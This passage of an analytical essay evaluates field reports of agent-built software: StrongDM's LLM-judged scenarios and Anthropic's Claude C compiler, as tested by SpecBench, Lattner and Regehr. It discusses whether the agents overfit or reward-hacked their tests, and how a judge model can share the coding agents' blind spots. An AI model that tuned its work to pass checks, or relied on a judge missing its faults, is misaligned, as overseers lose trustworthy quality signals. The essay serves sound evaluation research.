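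More faulty features get approved when the judge tends to miss the same kinds of faults that the agents tend to make. Suppose agents get 10% of features wrong, and the judge misses 10% of faulty features in general. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, 1% of all features are faulty and approved. If the judge misses half of the faults these agents tend to make, 5% are. Running the same scenarios more often would barely change that percentage.

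StrongDM does not appear to have answered the critique directly, but some of its practices bear on it. The team says on the company blog that humans define the scenarios the system must handle, so part of the check comes from people. The company also uses models from different makers. As of late September, StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026) listed GPT-5.6-sol for coordinating quality testing and Claude Opus 5.5 for security review. This weakens the simplest form of the objection, that one model is grading its own work, but does not fully answer it, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same public material and may misread a specification in the same way. StrongDM has not published how often people disagree with the judge about the same runs, which would be the most helpful measurement.

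The digital twins could also hide faults. If one agent misunderstands Okta's documentation while building the twin, and another makes the same mistake while writing the product, the scenario will pass but the product will fail with the real Okta. Willison reports a partial safeguard from Jay Taylor, who created the twins. The team required each twin to work with popular, publicly available client libraries for the service it copied. Those libraries are written for the real service, so they provide a check from outside the factory.

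Another company, HumanLayer, had a worse experience without code review. Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, says the company tried the approach in July 2025. When repeated prompting failed to fix a fault, an engineer had to investigate code that nobody had read for months, while users waited. Horthy now recommends restoring human review and making more design decisions before agents start coding, but concedes that available benchmarks cannot prove the broader claim that models let code quality decline over time. HumanLayer's experience points to a problem that user scenarios might never reveal, which is that faults can take longer to fix when nobody knows the code. It does not refute StrongDM's method, because Horthy does not describe an equivalent set of hidden scenarios.

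### How agents built Claude's C Compiler

Anthropic disclosed much more about its compiler in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture suite, a large collection of difficult C programs.

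Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and feedback. Agents first worked through test suites, then tried to compile open-source projects. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, Carlini used GCC, the established compiler, for most of the files and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the result failed, the fault involved the files compiled by Claude's compiler, and agents could narrow it down in parallel. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

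Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler on SpecBench's compiler task. It passed 45 of the 46 single-feature tests (97.8%) and 249 of the 299 hidden tests (83.3%). Most of the 50 hidden failures came from the 61 tests with invalid programs, such as those that declare the same variable twice or pass three arguments to a function that takes two. Claude's compiler accepted many of these programs without reporting an error. It passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combined features. If that rate holds for all 238 valid hidden programs, at least 43 of the 50 failures involved invalid programs.

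The development tests had not covered this requirement. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the torture suite checks that correct programs run correctly. The compiler's own end-to-end tests had the same limit. According to Anthropic's repository page, *Claude's C Compiler*, each test compiles a program, runs it, and compares its output and exit code with the expected ones. The format has no way to record that compilation should fail.

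The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler writer, identified this gap without a hidden suite in February, about three months before SpecBench appeared. The writer fed the compiler unusual examples from a book on the C standard and found that it failed to detect many forbidden constructions. The post also names a free collection of tests for the standard's 80 constraint clauses, which the agents could have used.

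### Why the 14.5-point gap does not measure tuning

Zhao and colleagues count this compiler's 14.5-point gap as reward hacking too, but its agents never used SpecBench's 46 single-feature tests, so the gap cannot show overfitting to them. Also, 150 of the 299 "hidden" tests came from the torture suite, which the agents used during development.

The size of the gap depends heavily on this mixture. Zhao and colleagues say that the compiler passes the full torture suite. On that assumption, the published figures imply the following:

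| Hidden tests counted | Passed, % | Gap from the 46 tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All 299 | 83.3 | 14.5 |
| Without the 150 from the torture suite | About 66 | About 31 |
| Without the 61 invalid programs | Over 97 | Less than 1 |

The same compiler's gap could therefore be almost zero or 31 points, depending on which tests the benchmark's designers included. The compiler is also a poor reference for how much harder SpecBench's hidden tests are, because its agents had practised on half of them. The result does show that the compiler doesn't support part of the C language, but that would be just as clear without the 46 tests.

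Zhao and colleagues also use the case to argue that careful human guidance does not prevent reward hacking. They describe continuous human supervision, but Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention. According to the repository page, a human wrote test cases but never worked interactively with Claude on the code. The case therefore provides little evidence of what close supervision would have achieved.

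SpecBench scored only one version, so its result is not a before-and-after comparison either.

### A before-and-after check with random programs

The compiler looked worse on valid programs from a new source than it did in SpecBench. Regehr (2026), whose research group created the random program generators Csmith and YARPGen, cites an early trial of the compiler posted on GitHub. The compiled code silently gave wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

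Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked the agent Codex to fix the fault. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs exposed no further errors. Regehr next ran about 200,000 Csmith programs, which also exposed none.

The Csmith result is more informative because Csmith's failures had not guided the repairs, as YARPGen's had, so Csmith served as a holdout. The failure rate on Csmith tests fell from 14% to below about 1 in 67,000 at 95% confidence. The test was informal, and someone else ran the first trial, possibly on a slightly different version. But neither chance nor a small version change is likely to explain so large an improvement.

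The random testing also helps answer a question that SpecBench left open, whether the agents had fitted the compiler to their own test programs. Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, had read the code and concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests". Lattner expected the compiler to generalize poorly beyond its test suite, and the first random trials support that view. Regehr had thought the design might be too specialized to repair, but 11 fixes were enough for the kinds of program that the two generators produce. Regehr expects other kinds of program to expose more faults. The random programs tested only whether valid code ran correctly, so the results don't show whether the repaired compiler rejects invalid code.

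### Records that would make field reports stronger

Field reports cover projects that few researchers could afford to repeat, and they reveal problems that an experimenter might not think to introduce, such as a test format that cannot express a required error. They are much weaker evidence of whether a method caused a result or how often it works. StrongDM, for example, did not build the same product without scenarios, so nobody can tell how much the scenarios contributed. Teams also choose which projects to write about, and only a handful of accounts have been published.

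Anthropic's report became better evidence because the company released the compiler and its full revision history. Zhao and colleagues, Lattner and Regehr could each examine it in a different way, and they found faults that Carlini's account had not listed. A team with a private product could still publish records that allow a similar check:

- *Results for each scenario on the old and new versions*, with repeated runs. These would show whether a revision helped and what it broke.
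- *A log of every holdout run*, including what the agents learned from it. Readers could then tell a holdout from visible tests and estimate the effect of reuse.
- *Rejected revisions and later failures.* The first would show what the scenarios caught, and faults reported by users would show what they missed.
- *A sample of the judge's verdicts checked by people*, with separate error rates for good and bad runs and the names of the models that wrote and judged the software.
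- *One result from a final test set*, written by people who had not seen the program.

A team could keep its current scenarios hidden and publish old ones once it retires them, along with the software versions they tested. To learn what the scenarios contribute, it would also need a comparison. For example, it could randomly assign features to be built with or without the scenario check, then score all of them on the same final tests.
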